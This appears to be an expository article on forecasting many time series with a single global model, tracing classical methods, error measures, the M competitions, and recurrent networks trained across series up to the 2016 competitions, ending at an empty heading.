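# Recurrent networks trained across many time series, and the M4 forecasting competition

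## One model per series or one model for all

For most of the history of time series forecasting, statisticians fitted a separate model to each series' past values to predict its future ones. A global forecasting model is a single model fitted to many series together and then used to forecast each one. Many global models are recurrent neural networks, which process a series one step at a time and carry a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. One of these networks, combined with a classical statistical method, won the 2018 M4 competition, a public contest to forecast 100,000 series.

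Suppose a retailer sells 5,000 products and has three years of monthly sales for each. To order stock, it wants a forecast of every product's sales in each of the next twelve months. That makes 60,000 forecasts, with only 36 past values for each product. Large firms face the same task on a much bigger scale. *Wielding Occam's razor* (Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) puts Walmart's range at about 200,000 products in more than 10,000 stores, or two billion combinations of product and store.

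Each product's sales record is a time series, a sequence of values $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_T$ in order of time. The forecast origin is the time of the last known value, and the horizon is the number of steps ahead to forecast, here twelve. A trend is a long-run rise or fall. Seasonality is a pattern tied to the calendar with a fixed period, such as a peak every December. Business cycles also rise and fall, but the textbook chapter *Time series patterns* separates them from seasonality because their length varies. Neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition, as Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir point out in *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (2022), so two methods can split the same sales record into trend and season differently.

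### Local, global and multivariate models

A very small model makes the difference between the approaches easy to see. It forecasts a product's sales next month as a linear function of its sales this month, $y_{i,t}$, where $i$ is the product and $t$ is the month.

- Local: $\hat y_{i,t+1} = a_i + b_i\,y_{i,t}$
- Global: $\hat y_{i,t+1} = a + b\,y_{i,t}$
- Multivariate: $\hat y_{i,t+1} = a_i + \sum_j b_{ij}\,y_{j,t}$

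In the local version, the retailer estimates $a_i$ and $b_i$ from product $i$ alone, which gives 10,000 coefficients for 5,000 products. The global version has only two coefficients, estimated from every product's history. Products sell on very different scales, so in practice the retailer would first divide each series by its mean or a similar measure of scale. The multivariate version lets every product's current sales affect every other product's forecast, and needs more than 25 million coefficients.

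People often confuse the last two. In the global model, the umbrella record helps determine $a$ and $b$. Once the retailer has those, it forecasts raincoat sales from the raincoat series alone, without using this month's umbrella sales.

Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*. They use "local" and "global" to describe how the parameters are estimated, which implies nothing about whether the series depend on one another. Their paper, written at Amazon, is mostly an attack on the division between "statistical" and "machine learning" methods, which they call "probably of a tribal nature". They instead list properties on which methods differ. Some are mathematical: whether a method is local or global, whether it gives a single number or a probability distribution, how much computation it needs, and whether it is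 linear or convex. Others have more to do with scientific culture, such as how far a method relies on data rather than on an assumed model, whether it combines several models, and whether it comes with statistical guarantees. Under this scheme, a linear regression can be global and a neural network can be local. A local exponential smoothing model and a global neural network therefore differ in at least two ways, and much of the later argument about the M4 result is over which difference was responsible for it.

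There are hybrids too, with some parameters shared and others particular to each series. The M4 winner is one.

A global model is attractive because it has more data to learn from. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, describe the local approach as the one with the fewest assumptions, since every series may come from a different process, but short series leave it very little data for estimation. The global approach uses all the data but applies the same function to every series, which looks restrictive when the series differ. A global model can also forecast series that were absent from its training data, as *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) notes. Our retailer could apply it to a product launched six months ago without fitting anything new.

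### The statistical methods that serve as yardsticks

The naïve forecast repeats the last known value at every horizon, $\hat y_{T+h} = y_T$. The seasonal naïve forecast repeats the value from the same season a year earlier, so next December's forecast is last December's sales. For a random walk (a series in which each value is the previous one plus fresh noise), the naïve forecast is the best possible. When Hewamalage and colleagues simulated such a series, the naïve forecast had a root mean squared error of 0.96, against 0.98 for a neural network and 1.01 for a random forest.

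Simple exponential smoothing, which Brown proposed in 1956, replaces the last value with a running average called the level:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting*, a teaching text, gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. Take $\alpha = 0.3$, a starting level of 100, and sales of 110, 104 and 120.

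- Month 1: $0.3 \times 110 + 0.7 \times 100 = 103$
- Month 2: $0.3 \times 104 + 0.7 \times 103 = 103.3$
- Month 3: $0.3 \times 120 + 0.7 \times 103.3 = 108.31$

The forecast for every later month is 108.31. The name comes from the weights in this calculation, which shrink by a factor of 0.7 with each month further back. The latest month has weight 0.3, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that 0.147.

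Holt's method adds a second smoothed quantity, the slope $b_t$, and forecasts $\ell_T + h\,b_T$. A straight line continued for long enough usually overshoots, so in 1985 Gardner and McKenzie proposed damping it. In the notation of Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, the damped forecast is

$$\hat y_{T+h} = \ell_T + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_T$$

with $\phi$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\phi = 1$ gives Holt's method back. With a slope of 2 units a month and $\phi = 0.9$, Holt's method adds 24 units after a year, while the damped version adds about 12.9 and can never add more than 18. Petropoulos and colleagues call damped smoothing very robust and hard to outperform.

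ETS, short for error, trend and seasonality, is the family that contains all of these and their seasonal versions, 30 models in total. The usual software, the `ets()` function in the *forecast* package for the R language, fits up to 15 of them to a series and keeps the one with the lowest corrected Akaike information criterion:

$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the history, $k$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. The last two terms penalise complexity, heavily so when the series is short. With 36 months, simple smoothing has three parameters (the smoothing parameter, the starting level and the error variance) and a penalty of 6.75. A model with an additive trend and a twelve-month seasonal pattern has 17 parameters and a penalty of 68, so it will be chosen only if it fits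 the retailer's data much better.

ARIMA models, which Box and Jenkins set out in 1970, work more like a regression. The forecaster first takes differences between successive values until the series no longer drifts, then predicts the next difference from past differences and past forecast errors. With one of each,

$$\Delta y_t = c + a\,\Delta y_{t-1} + m\,e_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$ and $e_t$ is the error at time $t$. Seasonal versions add terms from a year back. Choosing the number of terms used to take an expert. In 2008 Hyndman and Khandakar automated it: their procedure uses statistical tests to decide how often to difference, then adds or removes one term at a time for as long as the information criterion improves.

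The Theta method, published by Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos in 2000, begins with a straight trend line $T_t$ through the series. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) writes a "theta line" as $\theta y_t + (1-\theta)T_t$, up to a shift in the time index. Setting $\theta = 0$ gives the trend line, and setting $\theta = 2$ doubles every departure from it. The standard method extends the trend line, forecasts the $\theta = 2$ line by simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two. The result is nearly the same as applying simple exponential smoothing to the original series and adding a drift of half the trend's slope for each month ahead. If a test finds seasonality, the software removes it first and restores it at the end.

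*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) still uses Theta, ETS and ARIMA as its three base models, and reports their running times on series of 312 months. On one thread of a laptop processor, Theta took 8.4 milliseconds per series, ETS 0.45 seconds and ARIMA 1.1 seconds. At that speed, ARIMA would take about an hour and a half for the retailer's 5,000 products and about 70 years for Walmart's two billion combinations.

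### Recurrent networks

An ordinary feed-forward network takes a fixed window of past values and outputs a forecast, and keeps nothing from one window to the next. A recurrent network has a memory. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, give the simplest version, Elman's cell of 1990, as

$$h_t = \sigma(W h_{t-1} + V x_t + b), \qquad z_t = \tanh(W_o h_t + b_o)$$

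The input $x_t$ is the latest value of the series, or a short window of recent values. The hidden state $h_t$ is a list of perhaps 20 to 50 numbers, computed from the previous state and the new input. The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range 0 to 1, and $\tanh$ maps it into the range −1 to 1. A final linear layer turns the output $z_t$ into forecasts for the whole horizon.

Elman's cell has trouble with long sequences. Training adjusts the weights by tracing each error back through all the earlier steps, and at each step the signal is multiplied by another factor. Over many steps it tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up, so the network learns little about the distant past. The long short-term memory cell, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases this problem with a second kind of state, the cell state $C_t$, and three gates:

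$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + V_i x_t + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + V_f x_t + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + V_o x_t + b_o)$$
$$\tilde C_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + V_c x_t + b_c)$$
$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde C_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the tanh of the new cell state is passed to the hidden state. For example, suppose that for a single entry the old cell state is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.2 and the candidate is −0.4. The new cell state is $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-0.4) = 0.37$. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden state is $0.5 \times \tanh(0.37)$, or about 0.18.

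The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same at every time step. The quantities $h_t$ and $C_t$ are the state, which the network computes afresh as it runs through each series. The network also recomputes the gates at every step, but only the state carries over to the next. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a global recurrent network as one in which all series share the weights but each has its own state. The raincoat and umbrella series go through the same equations but produce different hidden states, and so different forecasts.

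Exponential smoothing also has a state, the single number $\ell_t$ (its level), and a weight, $\alpha$. The LSTM's cell update has the same form as the smoothing equation, with $f_t$ in place of $1-\alpha$ and $i_t$ in place of $\alpha$. However, the gates change from month to month with the data, whereas $\alpha$ is constant.

The extra machinery takes less computing time than one might expect. On a large weekly retail dataset, Januschowski and colleagues timed `ets()` at about 30 milliseconds per series. A recurrent network took about an hour to train and then about 100 milliseconds per series, on a laptop without a graphics processor, and it can be used for weeks before retraining.

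### Measuring the error

Averaging raw errors over many products would let the biggest sellers decide the result, so forecasters use measures without units. Two of them matter most here, because the M4 organisers built their overall score from them. One is sMAPE, the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, and the other is MASE, which stands for mean absolute scaled error. With forecasts $F_k$ and actual values $Y_k$ over a horizon $H$,

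$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\frac{|F_k - Y_k|}{(|F_k|+|Y_k|)/2}$$

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{1}{q}\cdot\frac{|Y_1 - F_1| + \dots + |Y_H - F_H|}{H}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{T-s}\sum_{t=s+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-s}|$$

The denominator of MASE, $q$, is the average error a naïve forecast would have made on the series' own history. The seasonal period $s$ is 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern and 1 for data without seasonality.

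In the smoothing example, the history was 110, 104 and 120, and the forecast was 108.31. If the next two months bring sales of 112 and 100, the absolute errors are 3.69 and 8.31. Dividing each error by the average of the forecast and actual value gives 3.3% and 8.0%, so sMAPE, their mean, is about 5.7%. MASE divides the mean absolute error, 6, by the average absolute month-to-month change in the history. Those changes were 6 and 16, which average 11, so MASE is 6/11, or about 0.55. The naïve forecast of 120 for both months would have given an sMAPE of 12.5% and a MASE of 1.27.

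As that last figure shows, the naïve forecast itself can have a MASE above 1, so a score above 1 does not necessarily mean "worse than naïve", though many readers take it that way. The denominator comes from one-step errors in the past, while the numerator covers longer horizons in the future, which are usually harder to forecast. Hyndman and Koehler, who proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), explain that a value of 2 means errors about twice as large as the naïve method's one-step errors on the historical data.

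sMAPE goes wrong near zero. If a product sells nothing in a month, any forecast other than zero gets the maximum of 200% for that month, whether the forecast was 0.01 or 1,000. If forecast and sales are both zero, the formula divides zero by zero. Hewamalage and colleagues had datasets with many zeros and used a variant whose denominator cannot fall below a fixed positive number. The measure is also less symmetric than its name: when actual sales are 100, a forecast of 150 costs 40% and a forecast of 50 costs 67%. Some textbooks leave out the absolute values in the denominator, and sMAPE can then even be negative.

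MASE works when a series contains zeros, but not when its past values barely change. If a product's sales never changed, the denominator is zero and MASE is undefined. If they changed by 0.1 a month on average, a later error of 5 gives a MASE of 50, and one such series can dominate an average over hundreds.

### Overfitting and held-out data

A model with enough free parameters can fit the noise in its training data as well as the pattern, which makes its forecasts worse. A good fit to past data does not reveal this overfitting, so forecasters hold out the end of each series, fit the model to the rest and score it on the held-out part. The retailer might fit on the first 24 months and test on the last 12. Forecasters can test once per series, using a fixed origin, or use a rolling origin, where they move the starting point of the forecast forward and repeat the test. The rolling origin gives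 more evidence from the same data but takes more computing. Anyone who also has to choose settings, such as the size of a network, needs another held-out stretch for that choice, because choosing the settings that do best on the test data makes the model look more accurate than it is.

Petropoulos and colleagues ran such a test on 50,045 monthly series and found that even the classical methods overfitted. As they let the ARIMA search consider larger models, average MASE fell from 0.962 with at most one term to 0.931 with four, then rose to 0.941 with eight, by which point the search took over four minutes per series. Exponential smoothing did better with eight candidate models (0.942) than with all 19 usable ones (1.046), mainly because the larger pool included exponentially growing trends that sometimes produced explosive forecasts.

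This risk is far greater for a neural network. An LSTM with 30 numbers in each of its two states and an input window of 15 months has 5,520 weights, not counting the output layer. A local model would have to learn them from the 36 sales figures of a single product, while a global model fitted to the retailer's whole range would have 180,000 figures to learn from.

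## Before 2016: simple methods win and neural networks disappoint

Before 2016, forecasters usually fitted a neural network to one series at a time, and its forecasts seldom beat exponential smoothing. This surprised few of them, because decades of tests had persuaded much of the field that complicated methods of any kind forecast no better than simple ones.

### From the 1979 study to M3

In the 1970s many statisticians assumed that each series followed some true model, and that a skilled analyst could find it by the procedure of Box and Jenkins, which meant building an ARIMA model by hand. In 1974 Newbold and Granger compared methods on 106 series and found that averaging the forecasts of several methods improved accuracy. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, quotes the statistician Maurice Priestley's objection that averaging could help only if the Box-Jenkins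 model was inadequate, since otherwise its forecast was already optimal.

Makridakis and Hibon (1979), in *Accuracy of Forecasting*, tested a wider range of methods on 111 series. Naïve2, which repeats the last value after adjusting for seasonality, did better than Box-Jenkins. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) puts its advantage over Box-Jenkins at 1.4% in mean absolute percentage error, and the advantage of simple exponential smoothing at 2.61%. The 1979 paper caused a heated argument at the Royal Statistical Society. Chris Chatfield suspected that the fault lay with the analysts rather than the method, saying they were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". His suspicion was reasonable because one person had run all the methods.

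Makridakis answered it by inviting experts to run their own methods on a larger collection. In this first M competition (M1), seven experts applied 24 methods to up to 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from firms, industries and countries. Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so its expert forecast only a sample of 111. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reported no overall winner. The average rank of simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data did not differ significantly from that of Box-Jenkins or any other leading method. A plain average of six methods was more accurate than each of the six, and more accurate than a weighted average whose weights were based on the methods' past fitting errors.

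Sophisticated methods did relatively well on macroeconomic series and badly on the noisier series from individual firms, a difference hidden by the overall averages. Parzen's method, for example, had an average error of 11.2% on the macroeconomic series and 18.4% on the firm series, though there were only about 35 of each. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that complex methods lose their advantage when a series is very noisy, and that some of them extend trends too far. They advised choosing a method according to the type of data, but most people mainly remembered that simple methods do as well as complex ones.

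M2 was much smaller, with 23 series from four companies and six macroeconomic series. It began in 1987 and ran in real time. Critics of M1 had complained that real forecasters know things that are not in the data, such as a coming strike. M2 therefore let participants question the companies, use their own judgement and revise their approach after a year's feedback. Chatfield co-authored the results. The changes did not affect the outcome, which the University of Nicosia's *M2 competition* page describes as "statistically identical" to that of M1.

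M3, which Makridakis and Hibon ran in 1998, had 3,003 series with between 14 and 126 observations each. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reprints the main scores. Averaged over all horizons, sMAPE was 13.0% for Theta, 13.6% for damped exponential smoothing, 14.0% for Box-Jenkins, 14.4% for simple exponential smoothing and 15.5% for Naïve2. Makridakis and Hibon again concluded that complexity did not improve accuracy. Hyndman is not convinced that M3 supported this conclusion. The original description of Theta was so complicated that nobody could have called the method simple in 2000, and it was 2003 before Hyndman and Billah showed that it amounts to exponential smoothing with a drift. The other top performer, the commercial program ForecastPro, is not simple by any standard; it chooses between exponential smoothing and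 ARIMA models for each series.

Even so, the competitions changed how forecasters worked. Hyndman credits M1 with shifting researchers' attention from the mathematical properties of models to forecast accuracy, and with making them wary of overfitting. A new method now had to beat exponential smoothing on held-out data.

### Neural networks in M3, NN3 and NN5

Only one neural network entered M3. *Automatic neural network modeling for univariate time series* (2000) describes the attempt to automate the choice of its structure, which normally takes an expert. The network had an error of 14.1%, slightly worse than Box-Jenkins and slightly better than simple exponential smoothing. Theta was more accurate than the network at every horizon.

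M3 had tested only one neural network, so in 2006 Sven Crone organised NN3, a competition for neural networks and related methods on 111 of the monthly M3 series. It received more than 60 algorithms, and a comparison published in 2011 evaluated 22 of them against 11 statistical methods. Theta had an sMAPE of 14.89%, the best network 15.18%, damped exponential smoothing 15.90% and the old M3 network 16.81%. No other network beat damped smoothing, although there had been some progress, since four beat the M3 network.

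*Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bandara, Bergmeir and Smyl, 2017) points out that the best network was a recurrent one. It was an echo state network, which keeps its random initial recurrent weights and trains only the output weights. That leaves far fewer weights to estimate, which may have helped on short series. The network ranked third on sMAPE but eleventh on MASE, where it scored 1.25 against Theta's 1.13.

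The later NN5 competition used daily withdrawals from British cash machines. Bandara and colleagues also list it among the competitions where networks did poorly. It mattered less than NN3, since Hyndman knew of no published results from any of NN3's successors.

### The 2018 comparison on M3 data

The most thorough test of local networks came out just before the M4 results. It began when Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos failed to replicate a 2017 paper that reported remarkably accurate forecasts of stock prices, which are close to random walks. They asked both authors for details, without success. They then looked for fair comparisons between machine learning and statistical methods, found hardly any, and ran their own.

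Makridakis and colleagues started from a 2010 study by Ahmed and co-authors, which compared eight machine learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series, each 81 to 126 months long, but included no statistical methods. They added eight statistical methods and two recurrent networks, an Elman network and an LSTM. They held out the last 18 months of each series, fitted every method to the rest, and averaged the errors over ten runs because a network's forecasts depend on its random starting weights.

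The researchers also tested ten ways of preparing the data on an ordinary feed-forward network and kept the one with the lowest MASE. It applied a power transformation to even out the variance, then removed the seasonality and any linear trend. They chose it using the same 18 months as the final scores, which gave the feed-forward network a small unfair advantage. They did not repeat the search for the recurrent networks.

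These are the results for forecasts one month ahead, ordered by sMAPE. The last column is the mean squared error on the training months, divided by the square of the series' mean.

| Method | Type | sMAPE (%) | MASE | Error of fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | Statistical | 7.12 | 0.47 | 2.30 |
| ARIMA | Statistical | 7.19 | 0.47 | 2.59 |
| Damped smoothing | Statistical | 7.19 | 0.48 | 2.33 |
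| Comb (average of three smoothing methods) | Statistical | 7.20 | 0.48 | 2.32 |
| Theta | Statistical | 7.23 | 0.48 | 2.36 |
| Simple smoothing | Statistical | 7.25 | 0.49 | 2.38 |
| Holt | Statistical | 7.32 | 0.48 | 2.35 |
| Bayesian neural network | Machine learning | 8.17 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| Feed-forward network | Machine learning | 8.39 | 0.55 | 2.11 |
| Naïve2 | Statistical | 8.58 | 0.56 | 3.66 |
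| Support vector regression | Machine learning | 8.88 | 0.61 | 2.11 |
| Gaussian process | Machine learning | 9.14 | 0.62 | 2.09 |
| Elman network | Machine learning | 9.48 | 0.54 | 1.98 |
| Kernel regression | Machine learning | 9.49 | 0.67 | 1.80 |
| Radial basis function network | Machine learning | 9.57 | 0.71 | 1.66 |
| Regression tree | Machine learning | 10.28 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | Machine learning | 11.49 | 0.80 | 3.30 |
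| LSTM | Machine learning | 11.67 | 0.72 | 1.84 |

Every machine learning method did worse than every statistical method except Naïve2 on both sMAPE and MASE. The LSTM, the most elaborate network in the study, had the highest sMAPE of all. The Elman network did poorly on sMAPE but ranked second among the machine learning methods on MASE.

Only the two best networks, neither of them recurrent, were tested at longer horizons. Over the full 18 months, the Bayesian network had an average sMAPE of 12.09% and the feed-forward network 12.29%, against 10.89% for Theta and 12.77% for Naïve2. The gap was much narrower on MASE, where the Bayesian network scored 0.93, slightly better than Holt's method at 0.94, and ARIMA led with 0.89. Training a separate network for each of the 18 horizons made the forecasts worse. For the feed-forward network, it also took about 4,000 times as long as the naïve forecast,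 compared with less than twice as long for Theta.

### A network and a hundred observations

Makridakis and colleagues saw "no obvious reason" why neural networks should forecast less accurately than ARIMA, since both choose their parameters by minimising an error. The last column of the table suggests that overfitting is a reason. Nine of the ten machine learning methods fitted the training months more closely than any statistical method did, but forecast worse than seven of the eight statistical methods.

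The LSTM overfitted because it had too many weights for such short series. After the researchers held out 18 months, between 63 and 108 observations of each series remained. Their LSTM had three inputs and six units, which comes to about 200 or 250 weights, depending on whether the inputs enter one at a time or together. That is at least twice the number of observations on most or all of the series. ARIMA's information criterion would have penalised so many parameters, but the recurrent networks trained for 500 passes through the data, with no rule to stop them when they began to fit noise.

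The Elman network had a different problem: the researchers gave it only linear activation functions, which made the whole network linear. With three inputs, it could compute only a weighted sum of three past values plus a constant. A linear regression does this with four coefficients, whereas the network used more than 50 weights. Its result is therefore weak evidence about recurrent networks in general, which get their flexibility from nonlinear functions.

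Bandara and colleagues argue that even a long business series may hold little useful data, because patterns change and often make the distant past a poor guide. When a company collects more data, they note, it usually gets more series rather than longer ones, and a local network cannot use the extra series.

All ten machine learning methods in the 2018 study were local. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues confirm this in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods* (2022), and report that a combination of global deep networks later beat ETS and ARIMA on the same series. The 2018 study was good evidence against fitting a small network to a single business series, but it did not test a network trained on all 1,045 series together. Makridakis and colleagues came close to this idea when they suggested, among other remedies, sorting the series into homogeneous groups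 and developing machine learning methods for each group.

### Pooling series that resemble one another

By then, economists had been pooling short series for half a century. In 1966 Balestra and Nerlove estimated a single model of natural gas demand from the yearly records of 36 American states. In their model, consumption in one year depended partly on consumption the year before, and one state's record was too short to estimate this effect reliably. When they combined the states' records without allowing for differences between them, the coefficient on the previous year's consumption came out above 1, which implied that gas appliances wore out at a negative rate. The estimate became plausible once they allowed for lasting differences between states. They wanted to measure demand rather than forecast it, but they had met the main difficulty with pooling, which is that a shared model can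 mistake differences between series for a pattern over time.

Duncan, Gorr and Szczypula applied pooling to forecasting in *Forecasting Analogous Time Series* (2001). By analogous series they meant series that follow similar patterns over time, as the sales of related products often do. Their method estimates a model for the whole group and another for each series, then combines the two sets of parameters. For a slope, the combination has the form

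$$b_i^{*} = w_i\,b_i + (1-w_i)\,b_{\text{group}}$$

where $b_i$ is the series' own estimate and the weight $w_i$ is larger when that estimate is more precise. Suppose one product's short history suggests growth of 8 units a month, while similar products grow by 2. If the product's own estimate gets a weight of 0.25, the combined slope is 3.5. The series keeps some individuality, but a few odd months can no longer send its forecast off course. Duncan and co-authors found that pooling helped most when series were volatile or contained outliers, and that simple ways of pooling were more accurate than complicated ones.

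Trapero, Kourentzes and Fildes (2015) used pooling where there was no data to fit a local model. A retailer planning the first promotion of a new product has no record of how that product's sales respond to a discount or a display. The researchers condensed the many overlapping features of promotions into a few, fitted a regression of sales on these to the pooled histories of established products, and applied it to the new one. The forecasts were more accurate than both the statistical benchmarks and the company experts' forecasts. Bandara and colleagues cite this as an early example of a model built across related series.

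In both forecasting studies, the researchers pooled only series they had reason to think were similar. This was sensible with a small linear model. Suppose the model predicts next month's sales from this month's using one coefficient, and the right coefficient is 0.9 for half the products and 0.1 for the rest. A pooled estimate of about 0.5 is wrong for all of them, and adding more products of the same two kinds does not improve it. Most forecasters thought any kind of pooling required similar series, until proofs published in 2020 and 2021 showed that a sufficiently flexible global model does not need them to be similar.

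## 2016 to 2018: recurrent networks trained across series

From 2016, several forecasters trained a single recurrent network on a whole collection of series, whereas earlier work on pooling had mostly used small linear models. Slawek Smyl, then a data scientist at Microsoft, won a small competition this way in 2016, and Artur Suilin won a much larger one in 2017. Researchers at Amazon used the same basic approach in two recurrent networks for forecasting demand, DeepAR and MQ-RNN.

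### How one network learns from many series

Bandara and colleagues describe the procedure for an LSTM based on Smyl's. For example, the retailer might want forecasts for twelve months and give the network fifteen months of data at a time.

1. Cut each series into pairs of windows. In the first pair, months 1 to 15 are the input and months 16 to 27 are the target. Then move both windows forward by one month and repeat. A 36-month series gives ten pairs.
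2. Put each pair on a common scale, for example by dividing all 27 values by the last value in the input window.
3. Set the hidden state to zero and run the network through the inputs of one series in order. At each step it updates its state and outputs twelve forecasts.
4. Compare the forecasts with the targets, and add up the errors over all windows and all series.
5. Change the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total error, then return to step 3.

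If $x_{i,t}$ is the input window of series $i$ that ends at month $t$, $z_{i,t}$ is its target and $\Theta$ stands for all the weights, the total error is

$$L(\Theta) = \sum_i \sum_t \left\lVert z_{i,t} - f(x_{i,t},\, h_{i,t-1};\, \Theta) \right\rVert^2$$

and each update is $\Theta \leftarrow \Theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\Theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice the network updates its weights after a small batch of examples instead of waiting for the whole collection. Bandara and colleagues used batches of 2 to 40 and at most 10 to 40 passes through the data.

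The series affect one another only through the sum over $i$. Every product's errors affect $\Theta$, which is then used to forecast all the products. To make a forecast, the retailer keeps the weights fixed, resets the state to zero and runs the network through one product's history. The last twelve outputs, converted back to the original scale, are the forecast.

A model with a single weight $b$ shows how this helps a short series. The model predicts that next month's change in sales will be $b$ times this month's change. Two established products both grew more slowly after their launch: A sold 100, 140 and 160 units in its first three months, and B sold 1,000, 1,200 and 1,300. Dividing by the first month's sales turns A's changes into 0.4 and 0.2, and B's into 0.2 and 0.1. The total squared error is

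$$(0.4b - 0.2)^2 + (0.2b - 0.1)^2$$

Training starts at $b = 1$, which would repeat the last change forever. The slope of the error there is 0.2, with 0.16 from A and 0.04 from B. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers $b$ to 0.8, the second lowers it to 0.68, and further updates bring it close to 0.5.

Product C is new and has sold 100 and then 130 units. With only one change so far, its own data are not enough to tell whether growth will continue or fade. With $b = 0.5$, the model predicts further changes of 15 and 7.5, which gives sales of 145 and 152.5. A straight line through C's two points would give 160 and 190, and the naïve forecast would be 130 for both months. Another new product, D, has sold 100 and then 110 units, and the same model predicts 115 and 117.5.

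C and D share $b$ but get different forecasts, because the model starts from each product's own last value and last change. Those two numbers serve as the hidden state. A and B influenced C's forecast only during training, through $b$.

An LSTM has thousands of weights in place of $b$, and training also determines what its state records. The network can therefore treat series differently in a way that one pooled coefficient cannot. If growth halves every month for some products and persists for others, the two groups will have different states after a few months, and the network can learn to forecast slowing growth for the first group and continued growth for the second. For a product with only two months of history, it can do little better than average the two forecasts.

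However, fitting all those weights requires a lot of data. *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020) notes that many collections contain too few series for a global recurrent network, and proposes generating artificial series from the real ones and training on both.

### Scale, seasonality and new products

Without the scaling in step 2, the biggest sellers would determine the weights. In raw units, product A contributes 1,600 to the slope of the squared error at $b = 1$ and product B contributes 40,000, because B sells more. Inputs with small values also have little influence on a network's learning, because the size of a weight's update depends on the strength of the signal that passes through it, as Smyl (2020) explains in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*.

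A common remedy is to rescale each whole series to the range 0 to 1. Smyl gives the example of two series of the same length and similar shape, one growing from 100 to 110 and the other from 100 to 200. After rescaling, both run from 0 to 1 and the network cannot distinguish them. A prediction of 1.1 for the next value becomes 111 for the first series and 210 for the second. These forecasts may be reasonable, but the network cannot learn that a series that has just doubled is more likely to level off than one that has grown by 10%. The values to forecast may also lie outside the range, and if a series has grown a great deal, rescaling shrinks the variation in its early part to almost nothing.

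Smyl therefore recommends scaling by a local value that follows the series. If we divide each series by its latest value, one runs from 0.91 to 1 and the other from 0.5 to 1, which preserves the difference in growth. Smyl's 2016 network took logarithms and then subtracted the last value of the trend in each input window, which amounts to the same kind of division. The M4 winner also scaled by a local value, but it learned how to smooth the series to get that value during training.

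Bandara and colleagues explain that, because the network's output has an upper limit, local scaling also limits how steep a forecast trend can be. The network can follow a series above any value in the training data, but roughly speaking it cannot forecast a steeper rise than the training data contains. They consider this restriction sensible, since forecasts of exponential growth often produce very large errors.

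A global network that receives the month as an input can learn a seasonal pattern from established products and apply it to a new one. Suppose December sales of established products are usually about 1.5 times their autumn average. If an umbrella launched in May sold 20 units a month in autumn, the network can forecast 30 for December, even though the umbrella has no earlier December sales. Exponential smoothing fitted only to the umbrella's seven months of sales would have no seasonal pattern to use.

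Many early global networks lost this advantage because their designers removed seasonality from each series before training and restored it in the forecast. Bandara and colleagues, like Smyl in 2016, used STL, a procedure that splits a series into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder. STL estimates the pattern from one series at a time and needs at least two full years of monthly data. Bandara and colleagues treated shorter series as non-seasonal.

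Removing seasonality before training can help because a network may not learn a seasonal pattern accurately from limited data, even though it can represent one in principle. In a 1999 study by Nelson and co-authors, networks forecast 68 monthly series from the first M competition more accurately after the researchers had removed the seasonality. A shared pattern is also of little use if the series peak in different months, or if nobody knows which calendar month each observation belongs to. Bandara and colleagues suggest leaving seasonality in when the dates are known and the patterns are similar, and removing it otherwise. They think it is best to try both on a validation set.

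Forecasters can also give the network an identifier for each series' product or category. The simplest identifier is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for that product or category. The network usually converts this into a short list of learned numbers, called an embedding. If each product has its own embedding, some parameters apply to only one series, so the model is no longer purely global. A product that was absent from training has no learned embedding of its own, but it can use the one for its category, such as "clothing". Category embeddings are therefore more useful for products with no sales history. The forecast then depends on the category, the calendar and any known plans, such as a launch promotion.

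### The CIF 2016 competition

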